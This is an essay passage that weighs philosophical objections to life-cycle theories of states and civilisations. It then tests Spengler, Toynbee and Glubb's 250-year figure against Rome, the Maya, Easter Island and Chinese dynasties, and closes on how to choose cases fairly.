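### Laws, trends and future knowledge

Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, but a trend stops when the conditions behind it change. One of his examples, which Farnam Street quotes, is Marx's claim that the means of production accumulate. We would hardly expect this to continue if the population were shrinking fast. Popper adds in brackets that the conditions behind a trend may sometimes be trends themselves, so Dunning is wrong to complain that he forgot one trend can sustain another. The same caution applies to the world economy's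 long run of growth.

In the preface to the 1957 edition, Popper added an argument about knowledge. The philosopher Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps, of which the first three do most of the work:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will later discover, because anyone who could do so would already know it.
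3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and could not have known how much farming would improve.

McDonough thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler. Spengler relied on an intuitive feeling for the destiny of a culture, and new scientific knowledge might not alter that destiny. McDonough gives two examples of people who learn something that ought to change their lives but does not. A clever boy of 13 with a habit of stealing hears from his uncle, a policeman, that he is heading for prison. He sincerely promises a priest that he will reform, but robs the church's collection box the same night. A woman learns from a psychiatrist that she ruins each relationship just as it is about to succeed, but a year later she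 disappears a few days before her wedding.

These examples expose a gap in Popper's argument. Knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every feature of it, so Popper's argument shows only that we cannot predict whatever depends on future discoveries. The examples give Oswald Spengler less support. The policeman was right about his nephew because he had spent 35 years watching boys like him, which is ordinary evidence from many cases. McDonough also defends Spengler by stressing that he never claimed to be doing science and called his discoveries "true for me". If so, Popper's argument does not apply to the theory, but no historical evidence can bear on it either.

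Life insurers offer a better model, because they can estimate quite accurately how many of their 70-year-old customers will die next year even though they cannot predict medical discoveries. Popper did not object to such forecasts. McDonough notes that Popper accepted economists' predictions of what will happen under certain conditions.

Rozov says that forecasters should state the limits within which a trend can operate and their assumption that no discovery or change of values will break those limits. If they cannot assume this, they should widen the forecast. Air pollution in Tokyo, for example, was rising at an alarming rate, but the trend reversed after the city raised its penalties on polluters every year and invested in cleaner technology. A forecast that the air would keep getting dirtier would have been reasonable if it had included the condition that policy stayed the same. Popper's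 argument therefore rules out an unconditional prophecy that the West must die by a certain century, but not an estimate of how likely a state of a given age and type is to fall in the next decade.

### Growth as a metaphor

Robert Nisbet (1969) made a different argument against the analogy in *Social Change and History*, which begins, "No one has ever seen a civilization die". He argued that we see wars, migrations and the overthrow of dynasties, but never see growth or decay in a society as we do in a plant, so these words are metaphors when we apply them to societies. Nisbet thought that even science would be poorer without metaphor. He objected when writers treat this metaphor as a description and infer that a society changes from within, irreversibly and in one direction, with each stage giving rise to the next.

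Nisbet's argument against those inferences is historical. He said that a particular institution in a particular place mostly stays the same over time. Large changes come in bursts, usually after an intrusion from outside, such as an invasion or a new trade route. Growth in an organism is gradual and comes from within, so these changes are not growth.

One of Nisbet's examples is the traditional Chinese family. By his account, it was full of conflict between generations and between the sexes, yet it kept the same basic structure for two thousand years or more. It began to change visibly towards the end of the nineteenth century, when the full force of Western trade, technology and ideas reached the interior. The sociologist Marion Levy knew this history well, but still held that the motive for change came mainly from strains inside the family. Nisbet replied that to show this, we would need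 to see the same change in a China that the West had not invaded.

Nisbet was equally doubtful that one stage produces the next. He quoted the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that the stages of human history follow one another without generating one another. The historian J. H. Hexter had examined the 1951 baseball season, in which the New York Giants made up a thirteen-game deficit and beat the Brooklyn Dodgers to the pennant. Statisticians had recorded the season day by day. Nisbet argued that even so complete a record does not show each result causing the next, and that historians of civilisations have far less to go on.

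Nobody has watched a star go through its whole life, but astronomers worked out the sequence by observing many stars of different ages and using nuclear physics to explain how a star gets from one state to another. The objection that nobody has seen a civilisation die is therefore weaker than it sounds. However, students of society often compare societies at different levels without explaining how a society gets from one level to another. Nisbet criticises the sociologist Talcott Parsons for this. Parsons placed Aboriginal Australian societies and the Shilluk of the upper Nile at different levels of one evolutionary series, although the two peoples had no connection with each other and neither had turned into the other. He had classified them by complexity, then read the classification as a history. To avoid this mistake, a researcher needs either records of the same society over time or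 an account of how societies move from one level to the next.

Dunning offers a more modest idea of a stage, in which an earlier stage need not produce a later one, but the later one may be impossible without it. For example, industrial cities need farmers who grow more food than they eat, but many farming societies never built industrial cities. These stages have an order but no set timing, so they support a stage model but not a life-cycle model.

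Nisbet's picture of stable institutions and outside shocks has its own weaknesses. Dunning says that Nisbet gave no evidence for one of his favourite examples, the near-permanence of caste in India. A historian of the ancient world reviewed *Social Change and History* for The New York Review of Books in 1970 and declined to judge Nisbet's assumption that tensions within a society seldom change it. The reviewer explained that we usually know about tensions in ancient societies only when they did produce change. The surviving records would therefore make internal conflict look more powerful than it was, and nobody can correct for this because the other tensions left no record. The reviewer also noted that Aristotle, whom Nisbet treated as a founder of the growth metaphor, had explained political revolutions by envy and economic rivalry at home as well as by interference from outside.

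None of this rules out a statistical version of the growth analogy. A researcher can estimate a hazard rate using only the dates when a set of states began and ended, without believing that states are alive. Nisbet himself allowed this kind of prediction. He wrote that if three things regularly occur together with a fourth, a scientist who finds the three may predict the fourth. He would probably add that age is not a cause, and that any link between age and collapse would still need explaining. The explanation may be that older states are larger, with longer borders and more enemies.

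Collapse after an outside shock can also be evidence of ageing. Influenza comes from outside the body, but it kills far more old people than young people, and this is one sign of ageing. Nisbet accepted that institutions sometimes withstand severe shocks. If young states survived invasions that destroyed old ones, that would be good evidence of ageing, even if every old state had fallen to a foreign army.

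### Whether a civilisation is one thing

The Russian-American sociologist Pitirim Sorokin thought that Oswald Spengler and Toynbee had gone wrong earlier, when they chose what to study. His objection runs as follows:

1. Only a whole whose parts depend on one another can be born, grow and die as a unit.
2. A civilisation is not such a whole. Some of its parts, such as a legal system or a religion, hang together well, but many others merely happen to exist in the same place at the same time.
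3. Therefore a civilisation cannot be born, grow or die as a unit.

Sorokin called an accidental collection of this kind a "congeries". Rome is an example. Roman law outlived the Roman state, Greek philosophy is still in use, and Christianity grew up within the empire and flourished after its western half fell. If these things never formed a single system, they could not have broken down as one.

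Sorokin had a grand theory of his own, in which a culture's dominant outlook swings over the centuries between faith and the evidence of the senses. He believed that these outlooks, unlike civilisations, were integrated, but his demand for proof of integration applies to them too. Nisbet lists him among the modern writers who used the life-cycle analogy.

The best reply to Sorokin is that unity comes in degrees. A state usually has one treasury, one army and one chain of command, and when all three stop working, something has ended even if people still speak the same language and worship in the same temples. Likewise, a company can cease to exist even though its staff and machines move to other firms. Sorokin's objection is therefore a good reason to test life-cycle models on states rather than civilisations, because states are clearer units. However, Oswald Spengler's theory in *The Decline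 of the West* was about cultures, so a study of how long states last could neither confirm nor refute it.

### Organisms do not choose

In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), the economist Edith Penrose criticised comparisons between business firms and organisms. An organism develops as it does because of the constitution it inherits, but a firm has no such inheritance and grows because the people who run it decide that it should. The regular growth of organisms therefore gives no reason to expect firms to pass through youth, maturity and old age. The same argument applies to states, because people run them too.

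Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of an earlier generation, had compared firms to the trees of a forest, which grow tall and then lose their vigour. He later made an exception for large companies owned by shareholders, which he thought often stagnate but do not readily die. A family firm weakens when an able founder dies and less able heirs take over. A company that can appoint new managers avoids this cause of decline. The exception supports Penrose because it shows that the course of a firm's life depends on how people organise it.

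Even so, choice does not rule out regularity. People choose whether and when to marry, yet statisticians find stable marriage rates at each age. In Ibn Khaldun's account, dynasties also decline through a series of choices, even though each makes sense to the person making it.

Nisbet collected evidence, for another purpose, that people leave most of their institutions alone for long periods, even when those institutions make them miserable. If he is right, people who could choose a different course may not do so. This weakens Penrose's objection but leaves a requirement close to Hesse's condition for a good analogy. Anyone who proposes a life cycle for firms or states has to name its cause and explain why leaders who see the decline coming do not stop it.

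### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People, unlike other organisms, can read forecasts about themselves. McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own prediction of revolution, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent it. A forecast can also bring about what it predicts, as when a warning that a bank will fail prompts depositors to withdraw their money.

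It may seem to follow that no published forecast about a society can be reliable. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this is not so for prices, and Herbert Simon showed the same for elections in that year. Their reasoning also works for the risk of a crisis. Let *p* be the published probability of a crisis, and let *f*(*p*) be the true probability once people have read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is correct if

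*f*(*p*) = *p*

If *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one such value must exist. When *p* is 0, *f*(*p*) is at least *p*, and when *p* is 1, it is at most *p*, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose the risk of a crisis would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and people's efforts to prevent it reduce the risk by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the published forecast. The risk after a forecast of *p* is then *f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60% will be wrong because the reaction cuts the risk to 30%, but a forecast of 40% will be right because the reaction cuts the risk to 40%.

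However, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and the reaction has to be smooth. If the risk were 60%, and a government ignored every warning up to 50% but cut the risk to 10% after any higher one, no published figure would be correct, because the risk would stay at 60% after a figure of 50% or less and fall to 10% after a higher one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a theory on states that have already ended, or by sealing a forecast until its date has passed. If they publish a forecast before then, they should state in advance what people would do if they took the warning seriously. Otherwise, if the crisis never arrives, they can claim that the warning worked.

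### What a usable law would need

In *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, the economist Joseph J. Spengler (1949) searched the historical and social-science literature for laws of the rise and fall of societies. He had expected to find testable principles, but he found fewer principles than he had hoped, and most were too imprecise to test. He concluded, "At present no satisfactory theory of societal growth exists". He did not conclude that the search was hopeless, however, and his account of the difficulties is largely a guide to doing it better.

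He wrote that no society is closed, so a researcher can easily mistake an external cause for an internal one. Nisbet later made a similar complaint about the economist W. W. Rostow, who described the stages of Britain's growth as if they had unfolded solely within Britain, although its industry depended on trade, people and ideas from elsewhere.

No two societies are alike. If they were, Joseph Spengler argued, a detailed study of one would reveal the law for all of them. Instead, researchers must compare many societies statistically, and the comparison will be informative only if the societies are similar enough. Even if they find a strong correlation, they must also show that much the same chain of events produced it in each society.

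Differences between societies can mislead researchers about whether societies age. For example, a group of 100 states that never age might include 50 fragile ones, with a 50% chance of ending in any century, and 50 sturdy ones, with a 10% chance. About 30 of the 100 would fall in the first century. Most of those would be fragile, so the survivors would be sturdier on average, and only about 24% of them would fall in the second century, then about 19% of the remainder in the third. A researcher who put all the states together would conclude that states grow safer with age, even though no state's risk had changed. The same effect could hide real ageing, because the weakest states would be gone before the others grew old.

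Joseph Spengler thought novelty might always make it difficult to find a lasting law of how societies develop. As societies develop, new things appear that can break the links on which an established correlation depends. He wrote that a lasting law could probably be found if societies only moved in cycles, but that as things are, any law will need revising from time to time. This resembles Popper's argument about knowledge, and the survey suggests why. It lists twenty influences on a society's output per head and attributes the largest and most lasting effects to technology and to scientific and educational resources, which new discoveries change most.

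He proposed starting with national states and comparing all of them, not a chosen few. Researchers would group states that closely resembled one another, measure long-run growth with short-term ups and downs removed, and trace the links between events in each state. They would then use theory to organise their findings. Because new conditions can arise, researchers also need to work out a law from earlier states and test it on later ones. If the law failed, the date of the failure might show what had changed. Success would give us some reason to trust the law for the next century, but no guarantee that it would hold.

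### Which objections leave room for a test

The objections differ in how much they rule out, and most of them also tell researchers what to do.

| Objection | What it rules out | What it asks of a test |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one case | Testing a law of world history as a whole | Many independent cases, listed before anyone looks at how they ended |
| Nobody can predict discoveries | Unconditional long-range prophecy | A forecast that states its conditions |
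| Growth is only a metaphor | Inferring causes from the order of stages alone | A record of outside shocks as well as internal troubles |
| A civilisation is not one whole | Treating a loose collection as something that dies | A unit with dates that historians can agree on |
| People choose | Borrowing a mechanism from biology | A cause that works through people's decisions |
| Forecasts change behaviour | Public forecasts when the reaction is unknown or abrupt | Past cases, or forecasts sealed until their date |
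| Societies are open, varied and changing | A permanent law | Groups of similar states, and a check on a later period |

Only the problem of the single case rules out every direct test of a life-cycle theory, and only for theories about the world as a whole. Dynasties, states and firms are numerous enough to count, and their beginnings and ends are often recorded. Oswald Spengler's theory, as McDonough defends it, is untestable for a different reason, which is the kind of knowledge it claims.

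## The historical cases each side cites

Most writers on the growth analogy have argued from a few famous histories rather than from counts of many dynasties or states. A single history can refute a rule that allows no exceptions. It can also show that a particular cause of decline is real, but not how common it is.

Some writers of Toynbee's day held that civilisations revive only when invaders bring in fresh blood. They pointed to Italy, where Goths and Lombards had settled some centuries before the Renaissance. Toynbee replied that Italy revived again in the nineteenth century, when it was unified, without any such settlement beforehand. This single counterexample refuted the rule, but it did not establish his own explanation, which was that the shock of conquest by Napoleon had caused the revival.

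Supporting cases are harder to weigh because their value as evidence depends on how the writer found them. If someone searches sixty empires for signs of internal decay and reports the ten best examples, those ten will look impressive whether or not decay is common, so readers also need to know about the other fifty.

### How Spengler and Toynbee fitted their cases

Oswald Spengler counted eight high cultures: Egyptian, Babylonian, Indian, Chinese, Classical, Arabian, Mexican and Western. He gave each a life of about a thousand years, with a spring, summer, autumn and winter. In winter, which he called "civilisation", creative work dries up, money and great cities dominate, and strongmen take power. He called two people "contemporary" if they lived at the same stage of their respective cultures, so he counted Alexander the Great and Napoleon as contemporaries.

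Two of Spengler's eight cultures needed special treatment. He dated the birth of Arabian culture to around the time of Christ, six centuries before Islam, and included the early Christians and Byzantium in it. Much of what these people built looks Greek or Roman, which he explained by arguing that an older civilisation had forced its forms on the younger one. He therefore counted the Pantheon in Rome as the first mosque. Mexican culture never grew old because the Spanish destroyed it, and he wrote that it died "like a sunflower whose head is struck off by one passing". If a theorist can move a culture's birth by six centuries and attribute an early end to conquest, history will rarely contradict his theory.

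Toynbee thought Spengler used too few cases, explained too little and let dogma override the facts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Toynbee, Arnold Joseph (1889–1975)*. In *A Study of History* (twelve volumes, 1934–1961), he compared about twenty civilisations. In his account, a civilisation grows while a "creative minority" finds answers to one challenge after another and everyone else willingly follows. It breaks down when the minority runs out of answers and rules by force. A "time of troubles" follows, then a "universal state" that unites the civilisation under one government, and finally disintegration.

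Toynbee denied that civilisations have a fixed lifespan. He argued that a society is only the common ground on which many people act, and that assigning it a set span is as foolish as insisting that every play have the same number of acts. A flat hazard rate would not contradict his theory, which depends on the order of the stages and therefore on where he placed them.

Toynbee placed the breakdown of Greek and Roman civilisation in 431 BC, when Athens and Sparta went to war. That makes nearly everything Rome achieved part of a decline, including the two centuries that Florus called Rome's manhood. Egypt outlived its universal state by about two thousand years, which he accounted for by saying that it had survived in a petrified condition.

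Toynbee's smaller patterns were just as loosely defined. In "withdrawal and return", a creative person or people retreats from the world and comes back with something new. Saint Paul fits well, because he went into the Arabian desert for three years before he began his mission. But Machiavelli never recovered the post in Florence that he lost in 1512, and Dante died in exile, so Toynbee counted Machiavelli's books and *The Divine Comedy* as their returns. He also held that Athens withdrew for two centuries, because it founded no colonies overseas in that time. If a withdrawal can last three years or two hundred, and a book can count as a return, most distinguished people and cities will fit the pattern.

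### Geyl's charge

The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl became Toynbee's most persistent critic. The two debated on BBC radio in January and March 1948, and Ensel (2022), in *Debating Toynbee after the Holocaust*, describes the quarrel that followed. Geyl found the first six volumes fascinating and beautifully written, but he objected that Toynbee called his method empirical while choosing the cases that supported him and presenting the awkward ones to suit his system. Geyl later wrote of "far-fetched comparisons" and "dizzying assumptions", and called the work prophecy.

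Toynbee replied that he had deliberately called the book a study of history and not a history, as a study of Shakespeare is not a play. This doesn't answer the charge that he selected his evidence, since a study can do that too. He gave a better reply in his last volume, *Reconsiderations*, where he discussed his critics' objections at length and changed his list of civilisations.

An essay in the Flemish review *Nieuw Vlaams Tijdschrift* was gentler. The essayist was grateful for Toynbee's idea that difficulties spur people to achieve more, but could not believe that all of history would fit one rigid sequence, because any factor a formula describes always acts together with others. On this view, Toynbee's ideas are useful as suggestions about particular cases but give no rule for predicting the next one.

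### Glubb's 250 years

Sir John Glubb, a British officer who had commanded the army of Transjordan, listed eleven empires with their dates in *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* (1976). This list looks easier to check.

| Empire | Years (longest first) | Glubb's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mamluk Empire | 267 | 1250–1517 |
| Britain | 250 | 1700–1950 |
| Spain | 250 | 1500–1750 |
| Ottoman Empire | 250 | 1320–1570 |
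| Assyria | 247 | 859–612 BC |
| Arab Empire | 246 | 634–880 |
| Romanov Russia | 234 | 1682–1916 |
| Roman Republic | 233 | 260–27 BC |
| Greece (Alexander and successors) | 231 | 331–100 BC |
| Persia | 208 | 538–330 BC |
| Roman Empire | 207 | 27 BC–AD 180 |

Glubb concluded that national greatness lasts about 250 years on average, and that this had not changed in 3,000 years. He explained the figure as ten generations of 25 years. Ibn Khaldun had also counted in generations but arrived at less than half that figure. In Glubb's account, nations pass through ages of pioneers, conquests, commerce, affluence, intellect and decadence. He held that internal factors make these life histories alike, while the falls differ because their causes are largely external.

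Glubb's own figures for how long empires lasted average 238 years, with a standard deviation of only about 18 years, or 8% of the average. Adult lifespans in rich countries have a standard deviation of about 15 years around an average near 80, or almost a fifth. If Glubb's figures are right, the lifespans of empires vary proportionally less than those of people.

His choice of dates explains much of this. He admitted that the dates were "largely arbitrary" and said he was exploring the facts without trying to prove anything. Each change below starts from his original list.

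| Change | New average (years) |
|---|---|
| Treat Rome as one empire, from 260 BC to the fall of Constantinople in 1453 | 390 |
| Treat Rome as one empire, but end it in the west in 476 | 292 |
| Split the Arab Empire where the ruling house changed, in 661 and 750 | 202 |
| Split it the same way, and follow the last house, the Abbasids, to 1258 | 231 |
| Date the Ottomans from 1299 to 1922 | 272 |
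| Add Nebuchadnezzar's Babylon, at 74 years | 225 |

If we make the first, fourth and fifth changes together, the average span is 387 years and the range is 27 to 1,712 years. A typical lifespan would require the spans to bunch together, and they no longer do so tightly.

Glubb could fairly reply that the Ottoman state's survival until 1922 doesn't matter, because he was measuring greatness. In *Empires strike back against false 250-year claim*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, Williams (2022) consulted historians about a motivational speaker's claim that no empire ever lasted longer than 250 years. The Cambridge historian Peter Sarris called that "pure fantasy", since the eastern Roman Empire outlived the western one by a thousand years. One such example is enough to refute the speaker's claim, but not Glubb's, which is about the average length of greatness.

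But Glubb was inconsistent in deciding when an empire's greatness ended. He ended the Roman Empire's in AD 180 because civil wars, rebellions and invasions followed, yet he counted the last sixty years of the Republic, which spent much of that time in civil war. He ended Ottoman greatness in 1570, although the Ottomans invaded Cyprus that year, went on to win it from Venice, and were still strong enough to besiege Vienna in 1683. He left Babylon out of his table because it had not lived its "full life-span", which assumes the lifespan that the table is supposed to establish. The table also omits Byzantium, as a reader of Isegoria's blog post *The Lives of Empires* (2014) noticed.

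A rough calculation shows how much the choice of dates could affect Glubb's table. Suppose that an empire's risk of ending each year did not depend on its age, and that the average lifespan was the same as Glubb's. About 9.3% of empires would last between 207 and 267 years, the range in his table, so he would have to search about 118 to find eleven. Now suppose that each empire has three defensible starting dates and three defensible ending dates, giving nine possible spans. If the nine were independent, the chance that at least one fell within the range would be 1 − (1 − 0.093)⁹, or about 58%, and he would need to search only about 19 empires. They are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. Even so, a writer who expected spans of about 250 years could honestly fill such a table by choosing among defensible dates.

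### The American anniversary

The United States celebrated its 250th birthday on 4 July 2026, and writers on the left and right used the number. Fanning (2026) argued for an end to American militarism in *Most Empires in History Fell by Age 250*, published on the left-wing site Truthout. Whitley (2026) called the birthday both a great accomplishment and a grim portent in *Fate of America*, a column on the conservative site Townhall. The site tagged the column with Glubb's name.

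*A test for America's 250th birthday* (2026), an opinion piece in the Californian student newspaper New University, applies the stages in detail and places the United States in decadence. It cites shopping videos on TikTok, a fall from 78% to 62% in the share of adults who call themselves Christian, and chief executives who earn 268 times as much as the median worker. Materialism and weakening religion are both on Glubb's closing list of the marks of decadence. Inequality is not on the list, but the welfare state and "an influx of foreigners" are. A conservative and a socialist could both place the same country in the last stage by pointing to different symptoms.

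The student writer also conceded that the timeline was inexact, and suggested that the theory would remain a coincidence if Americans recovered their common purpose but might prove valid if they did not. Neither result would be strong evidence for or against the theory, because many rival theories would also predict one country's decline, and Glubb had already allowed for exceptions.

The United States may not have been 250 years old in the relevant sense. Conn, in *Happy 250th Birthday America!*, points out that the states didn't ratify the Constitution until 1788, which would move the anniversary to 2038. Glubb included American pioneering in his pattern, but his table dates Rome from its mastery of Italy, and Britain from 1700, long after either was founded. Dating the United States in the same way, from its victory over Spain in 1898, would end its 250 years in 2148.

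Knowles (2026), in *America at 250*, noted how different Rome, Spain, the Ottomans and Britain looked at 250 years old. Counting from 1299, the Ottoman Empire reached that age in 1549, under Suleiman the Magnificent, when it was among the strongest powers in the world. Krause, in *Why You Shouldn't Learn History Through Memes*, objected that the word "empire" has no fixed definition across time and that we apply it to very different political bodies. In Beijing, the news account 长安街知事 (2026), in *为什么美国人不相信“美国还能撑250年”* ("Why Americans don't believe America can last another 250 years"), compared American political decay with China's "law of dynastic cycles". It cited a poll in which 38% of respondents expected that the United States would no longer be one country in 250 years.

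### Rome

Edward Gibbon called Rome's decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness", and life-cycle writers have often treated Rome as their model. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed a mechanism for decline from within. Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and rules, all of which use resources. They tend to start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, so each further addition brings less benefit. Eventually an addition takes more than it returns, leaving the society with little to meet a new emergency.

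In Tainter's account, Roman conquest at first paid for itself. After the plunder of Macedonia in 167 BC, citizens in Italy stopped paying direct tax. When Rome ran out of rich neighbours to conquer, it had to fund the defence of its long frontiers from each year's harvest. Third-century emperors reduced the silver in their main coin to less than 5%. Their successors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to support them, until many subjects gained little from the empire's survival. Tainter's theory doesn't give societies a fixed lifespan, because a new source of energy or wealth can raise the returns again. He dismissed Spengler's and Toynbee's explanations as mystical.

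The historian Peter Heather attributed the western Roman Empire's collapse mainly to outside pressure. In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), he argued from archaeological surveys that farming was flourishing in much of the fourth-century empire, so the state was not exhausted. The Huns then drove large groups of Goths to the frontier in 376, and others followed. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and the western government lost some of its richest tax revenue. It could then afford fewer soldiers, so it lost more provinces. A great fleet sailed to recover Africa in 468 but failed. If it had succeeded, the west might have lasted much longer.

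The eastern half of the empire is the best test of both accounts. The historian A. H. M. Jones observed in the 1960s that east and west shared most of their internal weaknesses, including heavy taxes and a swollen bureaucracy. The two halves were also equally old, yet the west had no emperor in Italy after 476 and the east lasted until 1453, so age cannot explain the difference. Geography explains part of it, because the straits at Constantinople protected the rich provinces of Asia and Egypt from invaders who crossed the Danube. Tainter could reply that the east was richer and could bear the same costs for longer. That is plausible, but it makes wealth the important variable.

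In a 2018 study, Joseph McConnell and colleagues measured lead pollution in Greenland's ice. Most of the lead came from smelting silver ore. The pollution fell sharply around when the Antonine Plague reached the Roman Empire in 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years. This gives some support to Glubb's date of 180 as an economic peak. But an epidemic probably caused the decline, and the western state survived the peak by three centuries. Lead pollution is also a better measure of mining than of farming, which employed most people.

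### The Classic Maya

Between about 750 and 900, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in what is now Guatemala and the neighbouring countries, lost their kings. Their sculptors stopped carving dated monuments, and most of the people eventually left. Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), blamed a growing population that cleared its forests and wore out its soil, constant warfare, drought, and kings who pursued their own glory. His account resembles a life cycle in which success leads to overgrowth and then to death.

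The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee organised a reply, *Questioning Collapse* (2010), which argued that writers such as Diamond mistake the end of a form of government for the end of a people. Northern cities such as Chichén Itzá flourished as the southern ones emptied. The last independent Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Diamond answered in *Nature* that it makes no sense to call a society resilient if most of its population has vanished. Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly because Diamond is describing the southern lowlands, where the loss was enormous, while McAnany and Yoffee are describing the Maya as a whole.

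Maya dynasties failed at very different ages, which counts against the idea that societies age. Tikal's dynasty began around AD 100, and its last royal monument dates from 869. Copán's began in 426, and its last royal monument dates from 822. The dynasty of Dos Pilas began in the 640s, and people abandoned the city in 761. The three dynasties were thus roughly 770, 400 and 110 years old when they failed, all within about a century. If each had aged separately, they should have failed at widely different dates. A shared cause fits better, though a writer who treats Maya civilisation as one organism could still say that it had grown old as a whole.

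Drought is an obvious shared cause, but the droughts recorded in a cave in northern Yucatán cannot explain the first failures, because many southern dynasties had already failed by then and the cave is far to the north. Daniel James and colleagues (2025) used a stalagmite from the cave that records rainfall season by season, and found eight droughts of at least three years each between 871 and 1021, one of which lasted 13 years. At Ucanal in Guatemala, Christina Halperin and colleagues (2024) found that people had publicly burned the bones and jewels of former rulers early in the ninth century. The city's people then put up new buildings under a new kind of leader, so they seem to have deliberately replaced one political order with another.

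### Easter Island

Diamond called Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, the clearest example of a society that destroyed itself by overusing its resources. In his account, the islanders felled their palms, partly to move their statues, and the soil eroded. The population, which he thought might have reached 15,000 or more, then fell into hunger, war and cannibalism before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. The story suits the growth analogy because the island was so isolated that no neighbour could have caused the disaster.

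The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo accept that the forest disappeared but dispute almost everything else in Diamond's account. They date settlement to around 1200, several centuries later than he did, and think rats ate many of the palm seeds. In their view, the population never exceeded a few thousand and crashed after European contact because of disease and the Peruvian slave raids of the 1860s. By 1877 only about 110 islanders were left.

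Two studies in 2024 strongly supported this side. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where farmers had spread stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. They found less than one square kilometre of them, far less than earlier estimates, and calculated that the island could have fed about 4,000 people.

Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. People in a small population share recent ancestors, which leaves long identical stretches in their DNA. The researchers used the lengths of these stretches to estimate how large the population was at different times. A crash in the 1600s would have been clear from the DNA. They found that the population grew steadily from the thirteenth century until European contact, and their simulations of a severe crash did not match the genomes.

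Fifteen people is a small number, but each genome carries traces of thousands of ancestors, so the result is stronger than it sounds. It removes the best-known example of a society that destroyed itself, though it doesn't rule out a modest or brief decline. The islanders cut down or lost their forest and went on living there, so environmental damage and collapse have to be recorded as separate events.

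### China

Traditional Chinese historians taught that a virtuous founder receives the Mandate of Heaven and that his corrupt descendants lose it. Later writers gave the cycle economic causes. Peace lets the population grow, powerful families collect land and avoid tax, the treasury empties, and the peasants left to pay the taxes rebel. In this life-cycle model, decline comes about through people's decisions. The Ming dynasty, which fell to a peasant rebellion in 1644, fits the model well.

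Several major Chinese dynasties also appear to support Glubb, but others were much shorter. The Tang lasted 289 years, the Song 319, the Ming 276 and the Qing 268. The Qin, who first united China, ruled it for 15 years, the Sui for 37 and the Mongol Yuan for 97. T. Greer, a commenter on Isegoria, redated ten Chinese states by Glubb's method, leaving out the years of chaos at each end. Their spans average about 160 years, well below Glubb's figure. When another reader asked why he had ended the Qing in 1850, Greer replied that Glubb had cut Rome's dates short in the same way.

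The rival reading is that only ruling families died. Each major dynasty took over the script, the classics and much of the administrative practice of earlier ones, and the Manchus who founded the Qing governed largely through Ming institutions. On this view, a change of dynasty was closer to a violent change of government than to the death of a civilisation. Toynbee later adopted this reading. He had first counted two Chinese civilisations, one of which died after the Han dynasty fell in 220, but in *Reconsiderations* he counted only one and so no longer recorded that death.

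China's continuity can also be exaggerated. After 316, rival states divided China for more than 250 years, many of them under rulers from the steppe, and Buddhism spread from India. One could argue that a civilisation died in that period. The continuity of Chinese civilisation is a serious problem for Spengler's thousand-year lifespan, but not for the theory of dynastic cycles, which is about dynasties rather than whole civilisations.

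Recent evidence bears on whether dynasties fell from within. Chaochao Gao and colleagues (2021) compared the dates of dynastic collapses over two thousand years with volcanic eruptions recorded in polar ice. Large eruptions cool the climate and ruin harvests, and no Chinese government could have caused them. The researchers found that collapses tended to follow eruptions. Using the frequency of warfare as a measure of existing stress, they also found that smaller eruptions were enough to bring down a dynasty already under stress, while large ones could do so without much prior stress. This comes close to the comparison needed to separate inner weakness from outside shocks, and it suggests that both matter. But because young dynasties can be under stress as easily as old ones, the study doesn't show that dynasties weaken with age.

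### Who suffers when a state falls

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies existential risk, interprets many of these cases differently in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths". They arise where rulers can seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons, and govern people who have nowhere else to go. Kemp argues that their elites take more and more for themselves, and that the resulting inequality leads to corruption, infighting and popular resentment. These weaken the society until a drought or invasion can bring it down.

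He adds that ordinary people often gained. Skeletons show that people in much of the former western empire grew taller after Rome fell. This is awkward for models in which growth and decline describe the health of a whole society, since the ruling part could collapse while many of the rest ate better. But survivors might have grown taller under any government, because plagues and wars had left fewer people to share the land and crowded Roman towns had spread disease.

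In Kemp's theory, as in Ibn Khaldun's, success slowly undermines what made the state strong. Kemp's theory predicts that the risk of collapse rises with inequality, and rises with a state's age only if inequality usually does too. Researchers could separate the effects of age and inequality by comparing old states that stayed fairly equal with young ones that did not.

### Choosing cases fairly

To select cases fairly, a researcher would fix the unit, the dates and the outcome before applying the theory. They could start from a list of states someone else compiled for another purpose, and use all of them or a random sample. Babylon, which lasted 74 years, would then count. So would the Soviet Union, which Glubb regarded as one of the two superpowers of his day and which broke up in 1991 after 69 years.

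The unit of study could be a state with one government that collects taxes. A researcher might date its start to the year it first governs land outside its homeland, and its end to the year it loses more than half its revenue, if it fails to regain that revenue within fifty years. The researcher would record what happened to the government, the population and the culture separately, because their fates differed among the Maya.

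Such a rule will sometimes give odd results. The eastern Roman Empire lost Egypt and Syria to the Arabs in the seventh century, and with them well over half its revenue, which it did not recover within fifty years. By this rule, the empire ended in the 640s, eight centuries before Constantinople fell. Most historians of Byzantium would object, and a researcher might reasonably choose a different rule for the next study. But the date has to stand in the current study, because a researcher who corrects each odd result by hand can end up with a list as regular as Glubb's.

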